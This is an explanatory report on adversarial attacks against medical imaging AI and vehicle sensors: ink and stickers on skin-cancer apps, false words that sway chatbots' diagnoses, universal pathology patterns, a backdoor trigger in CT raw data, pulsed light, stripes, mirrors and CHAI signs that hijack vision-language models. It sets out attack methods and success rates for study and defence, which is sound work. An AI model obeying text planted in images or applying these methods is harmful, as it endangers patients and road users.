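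A study of skin marks can photograph each lesion twice without a mark to measure how often the AI's answer changes anyway. The direction of the changes also matters. Ordinary variation should raise some scores and lower others, whereas the surgical ink that Winkler and colleagues tested shifted scores towards melanoma. False alarms rose from 17 to 58 on the same moles, so the ink is a far more likely explanation than chance differences between photographs.

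Attacks still matter even though these systems also fail on ordinary photographs, because a patient whose melanoma goes unflagged is in the same danger whether the cause was a designed pattern or a poor photograph. But people should be careful about inferring sabotage from a strange result. Young and colleagues list ink, hair, zoom, lighting and focus among the things that vary in everyday clinical photographs, and a violet line beside a mole looks the same whether a surgeon drew it for an operation or someone else drew it to trigger a warning.

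A designed pattern can still push the AI towards the answer the attacker wants on many different pictures, which ordinary variation usually can't do.

### Patterned stickers on phone cameras

In a 2025 *Scientific Reports* study, Oda and Takemoto put transparent stickers with small, barely visible dots on the cameras of mobile devices and ran three popular commercial skin cancer apps. They had no access to the apps' code, so they trained their own AI models, apparently as substitutes, on a public collection of 10,000 images of skin lesions.

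Managed Healthcare Executive's *Skin cancer detection apps shown vulnerable to camera sticker hacks study finds* reports that the sticker attack had success rates of 50% to 80% on melanoma images across the three apps. It affected images of benign moles less. Changed answers are more dangerous for melanomas because they can mean a missed cancer. Kügler and colleagues tested no suspected melanomas, so this experiment fills a gap in their work.

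These rates are high for an attack on unknown commercial software, and far above what Wang and colleagues found for commercial cars. This may be partly because a skin app can answer after a single photograph. A lens sticker also stays in the same place in front of the camera, so the attacker doesn't have to allow for the changes in distance and angle that affect a sticker on a sign. And an attacker who wants to hide a melanoma may only have to push a score below one threshold, whereas Li and colleagues had to make their classifier choose a particular wrong object.

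The size of the effect is less certain than its existence, because Managed Healthcare Executive doesn't give the number of images or a result for a plain sticker without dots. A plain film can soften the picture or add glare, and the networks that Young and colleagues tested were sensitive to smaller changes than that. It is therefore safer to treat the 50% to 80% as the effect of the whole sticker, not of its pattern alone.

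Someone first has to design and print a pattern that works, so the article's description of the attack as needing no technical skill is true only of putting the finished sticker on a phone. The sticker keeps working for as long as it stays on the camera, and it is easy to overlook because many people already put transparent protective films on their phone cameras. Oda and Takemoto name insurance fraud and sabotage by competitors among the possible motives.

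### Which results apply to systems in use?

Kügler and colleagues, Du-Harpur and colleagues and Wei's group all tested research networks that are now at least five years old. The surgical ink study involved an approved product but was carried out in 2018. These studies show that networks that otherwise perform well can have these weaknesses, but they do not give error rates for products available in 2026. Newer networks are not automatically safe. *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging* (Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2025) found that three black-box methods reliably made state-of-the-art skin image networks less accurate, although it too studied changes to the model's input, not marks on skin.

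Oda and Takemoto's three apps are the closest match to what the public can download, but they are a small part of the market. Dermatology Times describes a 2026 review that found 38 apps offering AI detection of skin cancer. Of the 420 dermatology apps of all kinds in that review, only 2% reported a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European rules.

Test results can also go out of date when a company updates its model. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* reports on two versions of DERM, a product that assesses skin lesions, in actual patient care. Both versions detected at least 96% of skin cancers. Specificity, the share of lesions without the disease that were correctly cleared, was 40.7% to 49.4% for the older version, depending on the hospital, and 70.1% to 73.4% for the newer one. Because the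 versions differ so much, an attack test on one would be weak evidence about the other. The figures come from ordinary patients, so they don't measure how either version would respond to a deliberate mark or sticker.

People also show skin photographs to general-purpose chatbots. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested three chatbots through their public websites in April 2026. They chose 52 dermoscopic images of 26 melanomas and 26 benign moles, all confirmed by histology, and asked each model about every image three times. In one version of the test, they added one small word stating the wrong diagnosis in a corner of the image. The table counts the majority answer for each image.

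| Model | Melanomas recognised (of 26) | Benign moles recognised (of 26) | Correct with the false word added (of 52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 26 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 20 | 1 |

Even without an attack, the models were only slightly better than guessing, and Gemini missed 22 of the 26 melanomas. With the false word, they did far worse than guessing. A model that answered at random would still get about half the answers right, so a score of zero means its answers followed the word. Hiding the word in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with an image, worked equally well.

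Güler and colleagues call this a worst case because they knew each diagnosis and always wrote the opposite. But an attacker who always writes "benign" doesn't need to know whether a mole is cancerous. With that word in the picture, the models recognised at most one of the 26 melanomas.

Both versions were digital-stage attacks, since the group edited existing files. The metadata version has no physical equivalent, but someone could get a word into a genuine photograph by placing a printed label beside the mole. Legible writing survives changes of angle, light and camera far better than a delicate pattern of pixels. A person would also notice it more easily, and the group did not test whether a real label would affect the models as much.

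Asking the chatbot again would not have exposed the problem. Over three attempts, each model contradicted itself on 15% to 25% of the clean images. With the false word added, it gave the same wrong answer almost every time, and its stated confidence was on average no lower than for the clean images. It also described other details, such as the patient's sex and the site of the lesion, about as accurately as before, so little else in the reply would have made a user suspicious.

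## Can pathology, eye and X-ray AI be misled before the image is recorded?

The evidence for pathology, eye scans and X-rays is thinner than for skin, where researchers put real ink on skin and stickers on phone cameras. None of the studies covered here deliberately changed a slide, an eye or a scanner and showed that the AI's answer changed as a result. Most altered images or measurements in software, and two physical attacks have only been proposed. The only effect that researchers have measured on real equipment is an accidental one, the sensitivity of pathology models to which hospital and scanner an image came from.

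In this table, "simulated" means that researchers tested the change only in software, whether or not they were imitating something physical.

| Case | What researchers did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern over microscope images | Added it to image files | Simulated |
| The same kind of pattern on a glass slide or coverslip | Described the idea | Only proposed |
| Differences between scanners and laboratories | Compared real scans | Physically demonstrated, but not an attack |
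| Uneven exposure in photographs of the retina | Changed the brightness of image files | Simulated |
| Contact lens that misleads an eye scanner's AI | Described the idea | Only proposed |
| Perturbations on chest X-rays and CT images | Added them to image files | Simulated |
| Hidden trigger in a CT scanner's raw measurements | Added it to the data in software | Simulated |

### One pattern for every microscope image

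Pathologists examine thin slices of stained tissue held between a glass slide and a thin glass coverslip. A slide scanner photographs the tissue through a microscope, and the image is so large that AI programs usually process it in small square tiles. Many of these programs start with a foundation model, a large network that turns each tile into a long list of numbers called features. A much smaller program then uses the features for a particular job, such as telling tumour from healthy tissue. A weakness in the foundation model can affect many programs built on it.

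Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, looked for one faint pattern that would spoil the features of almost any tile. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who tested commercial cars.) Let $x_n$ be one of $N$ clean tiles, $p$ the pattern and $f$ the foundation model. The attacker solves, in essence,

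$$\min_{|p_i| \le \epsilon}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{f(x_n)\cdot f(x_n+p)}{\|f(x_n)\|\,\|f(x_n+p)\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the features of the clean tile and those of the altered one. It is 1 if the two lists of features point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose a model produced only two features per tile, (0.8, 0.6) for the clean tile and (0.6, −0.8) for the altered one. The similarity would be 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and a classifier trained on clean features would have little basis for classifying the altered tile.

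The limit $\epsilon$ was 20 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and the altered tiles looked almost the same as the originals. Designing the pattern took 900 tiles and about 13 minutes on one graphics card. Using the full collection of 100,000 tiles made no significant difference.

The formula contains no diagnosis and no correct answer. This seems to be one reason the pattern works on models the attacker has never used, since it transferred less well when the group optimised for wrong labels instead. Hiding about half of the pattern at random at each step also helped it transfer, by keeping the attack from depending on any one part. It also helped to ignore the pattern's effect on the model's attention mechanism, which relates distant parts of a tile, because attention differs more between models than the response to local detail does.

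The test used tiles of nine tissue types from 50 patients whose tissue was not used in the design. The table shows the share of tiles that a simple classifier identified correctly using features from three of the foundation models.

| Foundation model | Attacker's access | Clean tiles | Tiles with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | Full | 97.37% | 12.27% |
| Virchow2 | None | 97.23% | 25.52% |
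| Prov-GigaPath | None | 96.42% | 48.69% |

Random guessing among nine types would score about 11%, so the features from UNI2-h had become almost useless. Accuracy also fell substantially for the other four foundation models tested and for two networks with a quite different architecture. On a set of lung and colon images, the accuracy of one of those two networks fell from 92.75% to 46.89%.

Random noise with the same limit of 20 had almost no effect, which fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw with handwritten digits in 2013. The noise may have been weaker on average than the designed pattern, because its values were spread evenly between −20 and 20, while many of the pattern's values were right at those limits. But that difference could hardly explain the fall from 97% to 12% with the designed pattern.

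Wang and colleagues think the pattern transfers so well because it contains small dark specks that resemble cell nuclei. The shape and density of nuclei are central to diagnosis, so every pathology model probably learns to rely on them. The pattern also has a faint grid that matches the 14 by 14 pixel squares into which these foundation models divide a tile. The pattern worked less well on smooth muscle, whose even texture gives the specks less to disrupt.

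### What the attacker gets for it

A universal pattern made the classifier misidentify tissue, but didn't steer it toward a chosen answer. The probabilities spread over several incorrect tissue types, so an attacker who wants a particular tumour to pass as healthy can't rely on this method.

More specific patterns can do more damage, but only on the images they suit. When the group designed a separate pattern for each tile in a set, accuracy fell to zero on those tiles but stayed at 95.00% on others. Patterns designed for one tissue type reduced accuracy to 29.80% on new tiles of that type. To use the most damaging version, an attacker would need a digital copy of the patient's own tissue image, and anyone who has that copy and can change it could tamper with the image directly instead of attacking the scanner.

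Doctors ask about the whole slide, not one tile at a time, and a program can combine thousands of tiles to answer. Wang and colleagues tested this with SlideChat, an AI assistant that answers questions about whole slides, using a pattern designed for the model SlideChat uses to read tiles. SlideChat's accuracy on whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors, which affects the choice of breast cancer treatment, fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. Its accuracy across all the diagnostic questions fell less, from 54.2% to 49.1%.

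The group concludes that combining tiles does not average out the damage. That's true of the receptor question, but overall accuracy, which was already poor, fell by five percentage points, far less than the collapse seen on single tiles. Slide-level results are a better guide for hospitals than single-tile results.

### Would the pattern survive a microscope?

Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could build such a pattern into glass slides or coverslips during manufacture or distribution, so that the scanner would record it together with the tissue. This would be a physical-stage attack, so a check for changes made after the scan would correctly pass the image, although software trained to recognise such patterns might still flag it. But in every test they reported, they added the pattern to image files, not to glass. The methods describe changing the pixel values directly in tiles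 of 224 by 224 pixels, with each pixel covering half a micrometre of tissue.

Focus would be the first obstacle for a pattern on the coverslip's outer surface. A standard coverslip is about 170 micrometres thick, so when a typical slide scanner focuses on the tissue, the light that reaches one pixel can pass through a patch of that surface up to about 200 micrometres wide. A whole tile is only 112 micrometres wide, so specks the size of nuclei would average out to a nearly even grey. A pattern on the glass surface that touches the tissue would look much sharper, though being a few micrometres out of focus could still blur it over several pixels.

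Wang and colleagues blurred the altered tiles in software, which undid much of the damage, but a pattern designed to account for the blur still worked. Designing a pattern this way follows the same principle as expectation over transformation, but they tested only a simple digital filter, not a microscope.

A light-absorbing coating on glass can only darken parts of the image, while the digital pattern brightens some parts and darkens others. The coating also darkens the parts it covers in proportion to the light there. Very roughly, a coating that lets through 92% of the light lowers the pixel value of a bright background from 240 to about 220, but lowers that of a dark nucleus only from 80 to about 73. The digital attack could subtract 20 from either.

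Alignment could also be a problem on a real slide. In the tests, the pattern sat in exactly the same position in every tile, and its grid lined up with the model's 14-pixel squares. With a real slide, the software decides where to cut the tiles, and the glass may lie at a slight angle in the scanner. The pattern was designed without random shifts or rotations, so there is little reason to expect it to tolerate them. The scanner's lens and colour processing would also matter, as the camera's did in Phan and colleagues' tests.

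So the pattern the group tested would probably lose most of its effect on a real slide. A coarser pattern might work better if it were designed with a measured model of the microscope, as Li and colleagues did for dots on a camera lens, but it would be easier to see. Nobody in the studies covered here has built either pattern.

### Real scanners and laboratories

There is much firmer evidence that pathology models respond to ordinary differences in how hospitals prepare and scan slides. Laboratories stain tissue slightly differently, and scanners differ in optics and colours. A model can learn these differences along with the biology, much as the skin network appears to have learned to associate surgical ink with melanoma.

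*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) introduces PathoROB, a public benchmark that includes a robustness index. The index compares how strongly a model's features reflect biology with how strongly they reflect where the image came from. For example, if the features of a tumour tile from hospital A are closest to those of tumour tiles from hospital B, the features mainly reflect biology. If they are closer to those of healthy tiles from hospital A, the model has grouped the images by hospital.

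If one hospital supplied nearly all the tumour images for such a comparison, nobody could tell whether the model had recognised the tumour or the hospital. The group therefore selected balanced sets of images from several medical centres, according to BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin. They also tested how the model behaved in use, including when making predictions for tiles and whole slides and when searching for similar cases.

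All 20 foundation models had robustness deficits. The index comes from *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, which had found the same problem in all ten models it covered. The finding has therefore held across more models and a broader set of tasks.

PathoROB can't be used to measure how much of this comes from the scanner, because hospitals also differ in their staining and patients. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) used 384 breast cancer slides scanned on five devices to separate the scanner's effect from differences in tissue and laboratory work. They tested 14 models and, as their title indicates, changing the scanner was enough to make the models less robust.

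The models were robust to random noise but not to a change of scanner, probably because noise differs from pixel to pixel and largely cancels out, while a scanner shifts colour and sharpness in the same way across the whole slide. Focusing doesn't remove these broad shifts, and they don't need to line up with anything. An attacker who wanted to mislead pathology AI through the glass might well find it more practical to alter the stain or choose the scanner than to print specks, though none of these studies tested that.

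### Exposure in photographs of the retina

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Screening programmes photograph the retina, and AI can grade the damage from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). These photographs are often unevenly lit because the camera's light has to enter and leave through the pupil, and some of it scatters inside the eye.

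In *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery* (2020), Cheng, Juefei-Xu and colleagues asked whether an attacker could disguise tampering as variation in exposure. They first multiplied each pixel by its own brightness factor, searching for factors that would make a network grade the disease incorrectly. This produced speckled images that no camera would take, because real exposure changes gradually across an image.

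They then used a technique from photography. The program makes several brighter and darker copies of one photograph and blends them in proportions that vary across the image. The attack consists of choosing these proportions. For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 0.40 in the original and 0.80 in a copy with twice the exposure, blending nine parts of the original with one part of the copy gives 0.44. To keep the changes smooth, the program separates each copy into layers of coarse and fine detail, blends layer by layer and puts the result back together.

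In tests on a public collection of retinal photographs with three networks, the attack succeeded 98.1% to 99.7% of the time when the attacker had full access to the network. The images stayed very close to the originals, scoring at least 0.97 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical. The same images succeeded only 7.8% to 10.9% of the time against the two networks the attacker had not used.

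Some of that loss came from making the images look natural. When the group skipped the separation into layers, the success rate of images made for one network and tried on another rose from 9.5% to 45.2%, but the speckle came back. As an alternative, they let each new pixel draw on its neighbours as well, which gives the program far more to adjust. This version succeeded on other networks 24.9% to 84.6% of the time, depending on the pair of networks. Its similarity score was 0.7 at best, and the pictures tended to look over-exposed.

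Nobody used a camera in this work. The calculation starts from a finished photograph and produces a different change for each one, so an attacker can't use it to set the lights beforehand. No lamp could light a retina to match the resulting map either. The version that transfers is only partly a change in exposure, because mixing a pixel with its neighbours can also blur or sharpen the picture.

Cheng and colleagues take the over-exposed results as a sign that the networks are sensitive to exposure and low contrast. If they are right, turning up the light might be enough to produce a wrong grade, without any optimisation. They didn't compare the attack with plain over-exposed photographs, although anyone can over-expose a retinal photograph and the effect would have been easy to simulate. It is therefore unclear how much of the 84.6% is due to the attack and how much to poor image quality.

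### The contact lens

In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) give the example of an attack in which a patient wears a contact lens that would change the answer of the AI in a retinal scanner. Neither staff nor the scanner would detect the lens. The example illustrates a method for listing threats, and the group did not make or test such a lens. Most of them work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security.

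Their scanner uses optical coherence tomography (OCT), which scans the retina with a beam of light and measures reflections from different depths. A fine pattern on a contact lens is unlikely to work against it, because the beam normally pivots near the pupil and so passes through almost the same small area of the lens wherever it lands on the retina. A mark there would tend to dim or blur the whole scan and could not easily add a pattern to it. It is not known whether a general loss of quality could push the AI towards a wrong answer that helps an attacker, and staff might just repeat a poor scan.

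### Chest X-rays and CT images

Many AI programs for chest images appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic, and attacks on them soon followed. In *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020) studied universal perturbations for chest X-rays, both to cause any error and to obtain a chosen answer. Universal perturbations were thus in use in medical imaging well before the pathology pattern of 2026. Takemoto later worked on the phone camera stickers for skin cancer apps.

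De Aguiar, Marcomini and colleagues (2022) tested digital attacks in *Evaluation of the impact of physical adversarial attacks on deep learning models*, despite the word "physical" in the title. They added calculated perturbations to the test images and did not alter the patient, X-ray tube or detector. They used the fast gradient sign method, the simplest of the methods that Kurakin and colleagues had tested. Of the five networks, MobileNet's performance fell the most, from 98.61% to 67.73%, and VGG16's fell the least.

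Li and Liu (2023), in *The Threat of Adversarial Attack on a COVID-19 CT Image-Based Deep Learning*, used the same method on CT images. Their network's accuracy on scans from people without COVID-19 fell from 80% to 0%. The network was already a weak diagnostic tool before the attack, with an average accuracy of only 76.27% over both groups.

A physical attack on X-ray AI would need a material that absorbs X-rays, because the image records how much radiation gets through the body. Ink on the skin would have almost no effect. Anything dense enough to show up would cast a shadow that a radiographer might recognise as a foreign object, and a faint pattern across the whole image would need a sheet of material with precisely varying thickness. None of the studies covered here tried such an attack.

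### A trigger in the raw data of a CT scanner

In CT research, the attack closest to the sensor targets the scanner's raw measurements. A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and measures how much reaches the detector. A computer then reconstructs the image from these measurements. Yang, Chen and colleagues put a hidden trigger in this raw data in *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System*, presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI in 2024.

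The trigger works only on a model that somebody has already corrupted during training, called a backdoored model, as does the corner mark in Oyama and colleagues' stop sign example. CT is harder to attack because reconstruction spreads a change in one measurement across the picture, so a carelessly chosen trigger leaves streaks and noise that a doctor would see.

Yang and colleagues therefore calculated how errors in the reconstruction and in the diagnosis depend on each part of the image, and used both to shape the trigger. When they used only the diagnostic errors, the attack succeeded every time but ruined the image. Using both lowered the success rate to 98.38% and left no noticeable difference in the image. The backdoored model still classified 99.18% of ordinary scans correctly, compared with 99.83% for a clean model, so a routine accuracy test would be unlikely to expose it.

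The attack's success rate rose sharply with the trigger's strength, from 2.70% at a tenth of the chosen strength to 97.86% at three tenths. Image quality was almost the same at both strengths.

These percentages may be unreliable. The data came from 104 people with COVID-19 and 56 without, and the group split the images at random into training and test sets. A CT scan consists of many similar slices, so slices from one person may have ended up in both sets, which would make the task easier. The paper also doesn't explain how the group got raw measurements from a public collection of scans. They may well have calculated the measurements backwards from finished images, which would leave out much of what a real detector does.

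The group calls the attack "pre-imaging" because the trigger enters before there is a picture. Strictly, though, it is a digital-stage attack rather than a physical one, because it changes the numbers that the detector has already produced from the X-rays. It is also an injection attack if the false data enters through the link behind the detector.

An object taped to the patient could not easily reproduce the effect of the learned trigger. As the scanner turns, a small object leaves a smooth curve in the measurements, and the reconstruction shows it as an object. The learned trigger is a pattern of numbers that need not correspond to anything that could exist in the scanner.

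Yang and colleagues argue that their attack is easier for a hacker than earlier ones because it requires access only to the scanner, not to the diagnostic model. But their method includes training that model on poisoned data, so an attacker would need to corrupt the model at some point, perhaps through its supplier, and then also get into the scanner or its data link.

Whether a hardware check would help depends on where the attacker alters the data. If the detector attached a message authentication code (MAC) to its measurements, as Oyama and colleagues' prototype does for a camera, the check would detect a trigger added on the way to the reconstruction computer. It would miss changes that malicious software made before the detector computed the MAC, because the false data would carry a valid code.

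## Can a sensor be made to report something false?

In the CT attack, somebody altered measurements after the detector had produced them correctly. An attacker can also interfere earlier and make a working sensor produce a wrong measurement. Every sensor converts one physical quantity into another, a process called transduction. The result is usually a voltage, which is then converted into a number. The software receives only the number, and anything that produces the same voltage produces the same number.

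### From a voltage to a number

Suppose an electronic thermometer produces 10 millivolts for every degree Celsius. At 37 °C the voltage is 370 millivolts, which a converter measures and reports as 37. If radio waves from a nearby transmitter add 20 millivolts to the sensor's wire, the converter measures 390 millivolts and reports 39. In general,

$$\text{reported value} = \frac{V_{\text{sensor}} + V_{\text{added}}}{s}$$

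where $s$ is the number of millivolts per unit. The software can't separate the two voltages because it receives only their sum. A patient with a fever and a healthy patient beside a transmitter give the same reading.

This is a physical-stage attack, so a hardware check that begins after the converter will correctly confirm that the sensor reported 39.

Some attackers use the quantity the sensor is built to measure, such as light aimed at a camera. Others use something that shouldn't affect the sensor, such as radio waves or ultrasound that disturbs a camera's stabiliser. Shielding and filters can reduce unwanted radio waves and sound, but a camera can't work if it blocks light.

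### Pulsed light and cameras that merge exposures

A single exposure often can't capture both a bright sky and a dark doorway. Many cameras therefore take several pictures in quick succession, with short exposures for bright areas and long ones for dark areas, and merge them. This common form of high dynamic range (HDR) imaging relies on the lighting staying nearly the same throughout the sequence. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) aimed a pulsed lamp at the camera so that the lighting changed during the sequence.

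Suppose, for example, that a wall sends the camera 1 unit of light per millisecond. A 1-millisecond exposure collects 1 unit and a 50-millisecond exposure collects 50, so after dividing by exposure time, both give a brightness of 1. If a flash adds 100 units during the long exposure only, that exposure gives a brightness of 3 while the short one still gives 1. The camera then has to merge two pictures that show the same wall at different brightnesses. A steady lamp wouldn't cause this mismatch because it adds light to each exposure in proportion to the exposure's length.

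The result depends on the camera, which might treat the long exposure as overexposed and rely on the short one, which contains very little in a dark room. That would explain why added light can darken a picture, but the group couldn't confirm it because manufacturers keep their merging software secret and only the finished pictures could be observed. The attacker doesn't need to know the software or match the camera's timing exactly, but the lamp needs a clear line of sight.

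The group tested seven cameras indoors in low light, with the lamp 2 metres away. They compared the attack with a steady light of matching brightness and a light that flashed at random rates. The table shows the share of frames that were at least 80% darker under the attack than under each comparison light. The three cameras not listed had no such frames.

| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashing |
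|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera, without HDR | 1.0% | 6.3% |

These percentages are easy to misread because they compare the attack with steady lamplight, which brightens a dark room. On the Wyze, a home security camera, the median brightness was 11.2 with no lamp, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under the attack. An 80% drop from the steady-light level gives 13.6, so by these figures a frame could count as extremely dark while being slightly brighter than the room with no lamp.

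A lamp shining at the camera left the picture no brighter than before, which is still strange. The Wyze also switched on its own spotlight or infrared light in all 10 trials of the attack and in none of the 20 trials with the comparison lights, which is the clearest evidence that the timing of the pulses mattered. By contrast, half of the iPhone's frames were nearly black compared with those under steady light, yet its median frame was about three times as bright.

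The camera without HDR also produced darkened frames, so HDR merging may account for only some of the effect on the other cameras. Using a milder threshold, 27.0% of its frames were at least 50% darker than under steady light, and 30.3% were at least 50% darker than under random flashing. Pulsed light evidently disturbs other parts of a camera too, perhaps the automatic exposure.

Distance and daylight weaken the attack. In simulations, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daytime scenes the brightness changed by less than about 8% even at the closest settings. On the real iPhone, the median change in brightness was about 60 units in darkness and 6 in a dimly lit room.

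Domeke and colleagues also tried the attack on a parked car running OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program, with the lamp 3 metres directly in front of the car's camera. With an object ahead and the lamp off, the display showed a blocked path in red. Under the pulsed light, it showed no path. The area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker in 23.0% of frames, while a speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter and the picture filled with glare.

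The car test didn't include a steady lamp for comparison, so ordinary glare might have had the same effect on the display. The group doesn't claim that the software failed to detect the objects or would have driven wrongly.

The group's proposed remedy compares the exposures before merging them and leaves out one that doesn't fit. It found the corrupted exposure in all 756 simulated night scenes, but the group had corrupted only the long exposure in each. The group doesn't expect the attack to carry over directly to some newer sensors, which capture bright and dark detail at the same moment.

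### Stripes that shift a stereo camera's distances

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, so a nearby object appears in a slightly different position in each picture. The software measures this shift and calculates the distance:

$$Z = \frac{k}{d}$$

Here $Z$ is the distance, $d$ is the shift in pixels and $k$ is a constant that depends on the camera. If $k$ is 80, an object with a shift of 8 pixels is 10 metres away.

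To measure the shift, the software has to find the same point in both pictures. Repeating stripes make this difficult because each stripe looks like the next. Suppose the stripes are 4 pixels apart. If the software matches a stripe with its neighbour, it measures a shift of 4 or 12 pixels instead of 8, and the object appears to be 20 or 6.7 metres away.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) showed in *Illusion of Depth* that an attacker can use simple repeating patterns, without machine learning, to closely control the error in a stereo camera's depth estimate. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras divide a scene into pixels and to the calibration of the two pictures. This is probably because neighbouring stripes never match exactly equally well in practice, and small errors from these two processes can make a false match look slightly better than the true one.

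The group tested two standard matching programs, three neural networks, a system that combines stereo with LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses) and two commercial cameras. With one of the cameras, the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or up to 12 metres closer. These distances don't measure how often an attack succeeds.

The researchers also tested the attack with a real vehicle at a controlled site. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the system under test judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was. A half-second attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. The tests at speeds of up to 40 km/h took place in a simulator.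 At 40 km/h, a car covers about 5.6 metres in half a second.

A false obstacle can do harm quickly, since one sudden stop may cause a rear-end collision. Making a car hit a real obstacle is harder because, as with hiding a road sign, the attack has to keep working until it is too late to brake.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the stereo research, points out that the problem can also occur without an attacker, for example when a camera faces a fence with regular stripes. Existing defences didn't stop the attack, so the group developed one that uses the software's similarity scores to detect and suppress false distances.

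Attackers can create false matches with lights as well. In *DoubleStar (2021)*, two strong light sources appear as bright spots in the pictures, and the software matches one with the other as if they were the same object, so it detects an obstacle that isn't there. Software that estimates distance from a single picture has no matching step, but the scratched lens described by He and colleagues can distort its estimates in another way.

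### LiDAR, mirrors and tape

LiDAR calculates distance from the time between sending a laser pulse and receiving its echo. An echo from 30 metres away returns after about 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). If the sensor accepts an attacker's pulse as the echo after 133 nanoseconds, it reports an object at 20 metres. The survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes early research in which a pulse generator replayed a LiDAR's pulses and made real objects appear closer or farther away.

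Sending false pulses to a moving car's LiDAR is difficult to sustain. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) explains that the attacker has to aim precisely, match the timing of the scan closely and keep interacting with the sensor. The paper instead considers malicious software hidden inside the LiDAR, which an attacker activates later with a signal from outside. The attacker must first get the software into the sensor, so checking the sensor's software could help against this attack, but it would not detect false pulses sent from outside.

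A mirror can fool a LiDAR sensor without electronics or timing. LiDAR calculates an object's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, but a mirror can send the pulse sideways to another object and return the echo by the same route. The sensor then places that object behind the mirror. If the mirror sends the pulse into open space, no echo returns and the mirror itself may go undetected. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) presents mirrors as a cheap alternative to laser equipment and specially made objects.

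An attacker can also cover a car's LiDAR or camera with a particular kind of tape. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, describes a study of this attack, *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*, which researchers in Munich presented at the vehicle security conference VehicleSec in August 2026. The attack requires physical contact, but Laskov notes that both sensors are accessible from outside and that owners rarely check them for tape.

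The name suggests that the tape bends light on its way to the sensor, so that objects appear in the wrong direction. If so, a bend of only 2 degrees would make a car 50 metres ahead appear about 1.7 metres to the side, or roughly half the width of a lane, though LiDAR would still measure nearly the right distance. Laskov's account is evidence that researchers have presented the attack, but it gives no test results, so it doesn't show how large an error the tape causes or how a car using the sensor would react.

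A car with several kinds of sensor can compare their readings, and pulsed light aimed at a camera doesn't affect radar or LiDAR. But those sensors may not recover the colour of a traffic light or the words on a sign, so they can't fully replace the camera. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, argues that attackers can also exploit the redundancy between sensors. Its simulation combines false infrared and LiDAR signals to attack the stage where the car merges its sensor data.

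### When the camera is right and the sign is false

The attacks so far in this section make a sensor record the wrong brightness, distance or direction. In Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues' *CHAI* (2025), the camera correctly records a scene in which the attacker has placed a sign. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and answers in text, then reads the sign and follows it as an instruction. CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI", where embodied AI means AI that controls a robot or vehicle.

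Simply holding up a sign often fails. In one example, a driving model ignored a sign reading "Proceed" while pedestrians were crossing, but followed it after Burbano and colleagues changed the sign's colours. They therefore search for an effective sign in two stages. First, a language model proposes short commands and uses the target model's answers to find which ones work. A second program then tries combinations of wording and colours, keeps the more successful ones and tries similar ones. The attacker can query the target model and knows its operator's instructions, but doesn't know its internals.

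The search counts how many pictures of a scene produce the wrong answer, so it favours signs that work from different views. Expectation over transformation uses the same principle. In a test where a drone had to choose a roof to land on, signs designed separately for each picture worked 84.35% of the time on those pictures and 48.44% on new ones. Signs designed for many pictures together worked 72.75% of the time on those pictures and 71.38% on new ones.

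The table gives the share of answers that matched what the attacker wanted. All the pictures were new to the search program. The group added the signs digitally in the first three rows and printed them on paper in the last two.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof, simulated scenes | 0.00% | 71.38% | 21.88% | 52.22% |
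| Drone looking for a police car, simulated scenes | 0.00% | 91.00% | 15.00% | 66.50% |
| Driving, images from a public road dataset | 2.08% | 81.92% | 33.08% | 51.25% |
| Small robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.28% | 87.76% | 17.40% | 54.29% |
| Small robot car, sign beside the vehicle ahead | 4.28% | 92.50% | 17.40% | 42.14% |

InternVL, an open model, looks more resistant. In the driving test, the sign raised its rate of unsafe answers by only about 18 percentage points. But it also gave the unsafe answer more often when there was no sign. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o is more vulnerable on new pictures because it is better at reading text. If they are right, a model that reads text better may be easier to mislead with a false sign.

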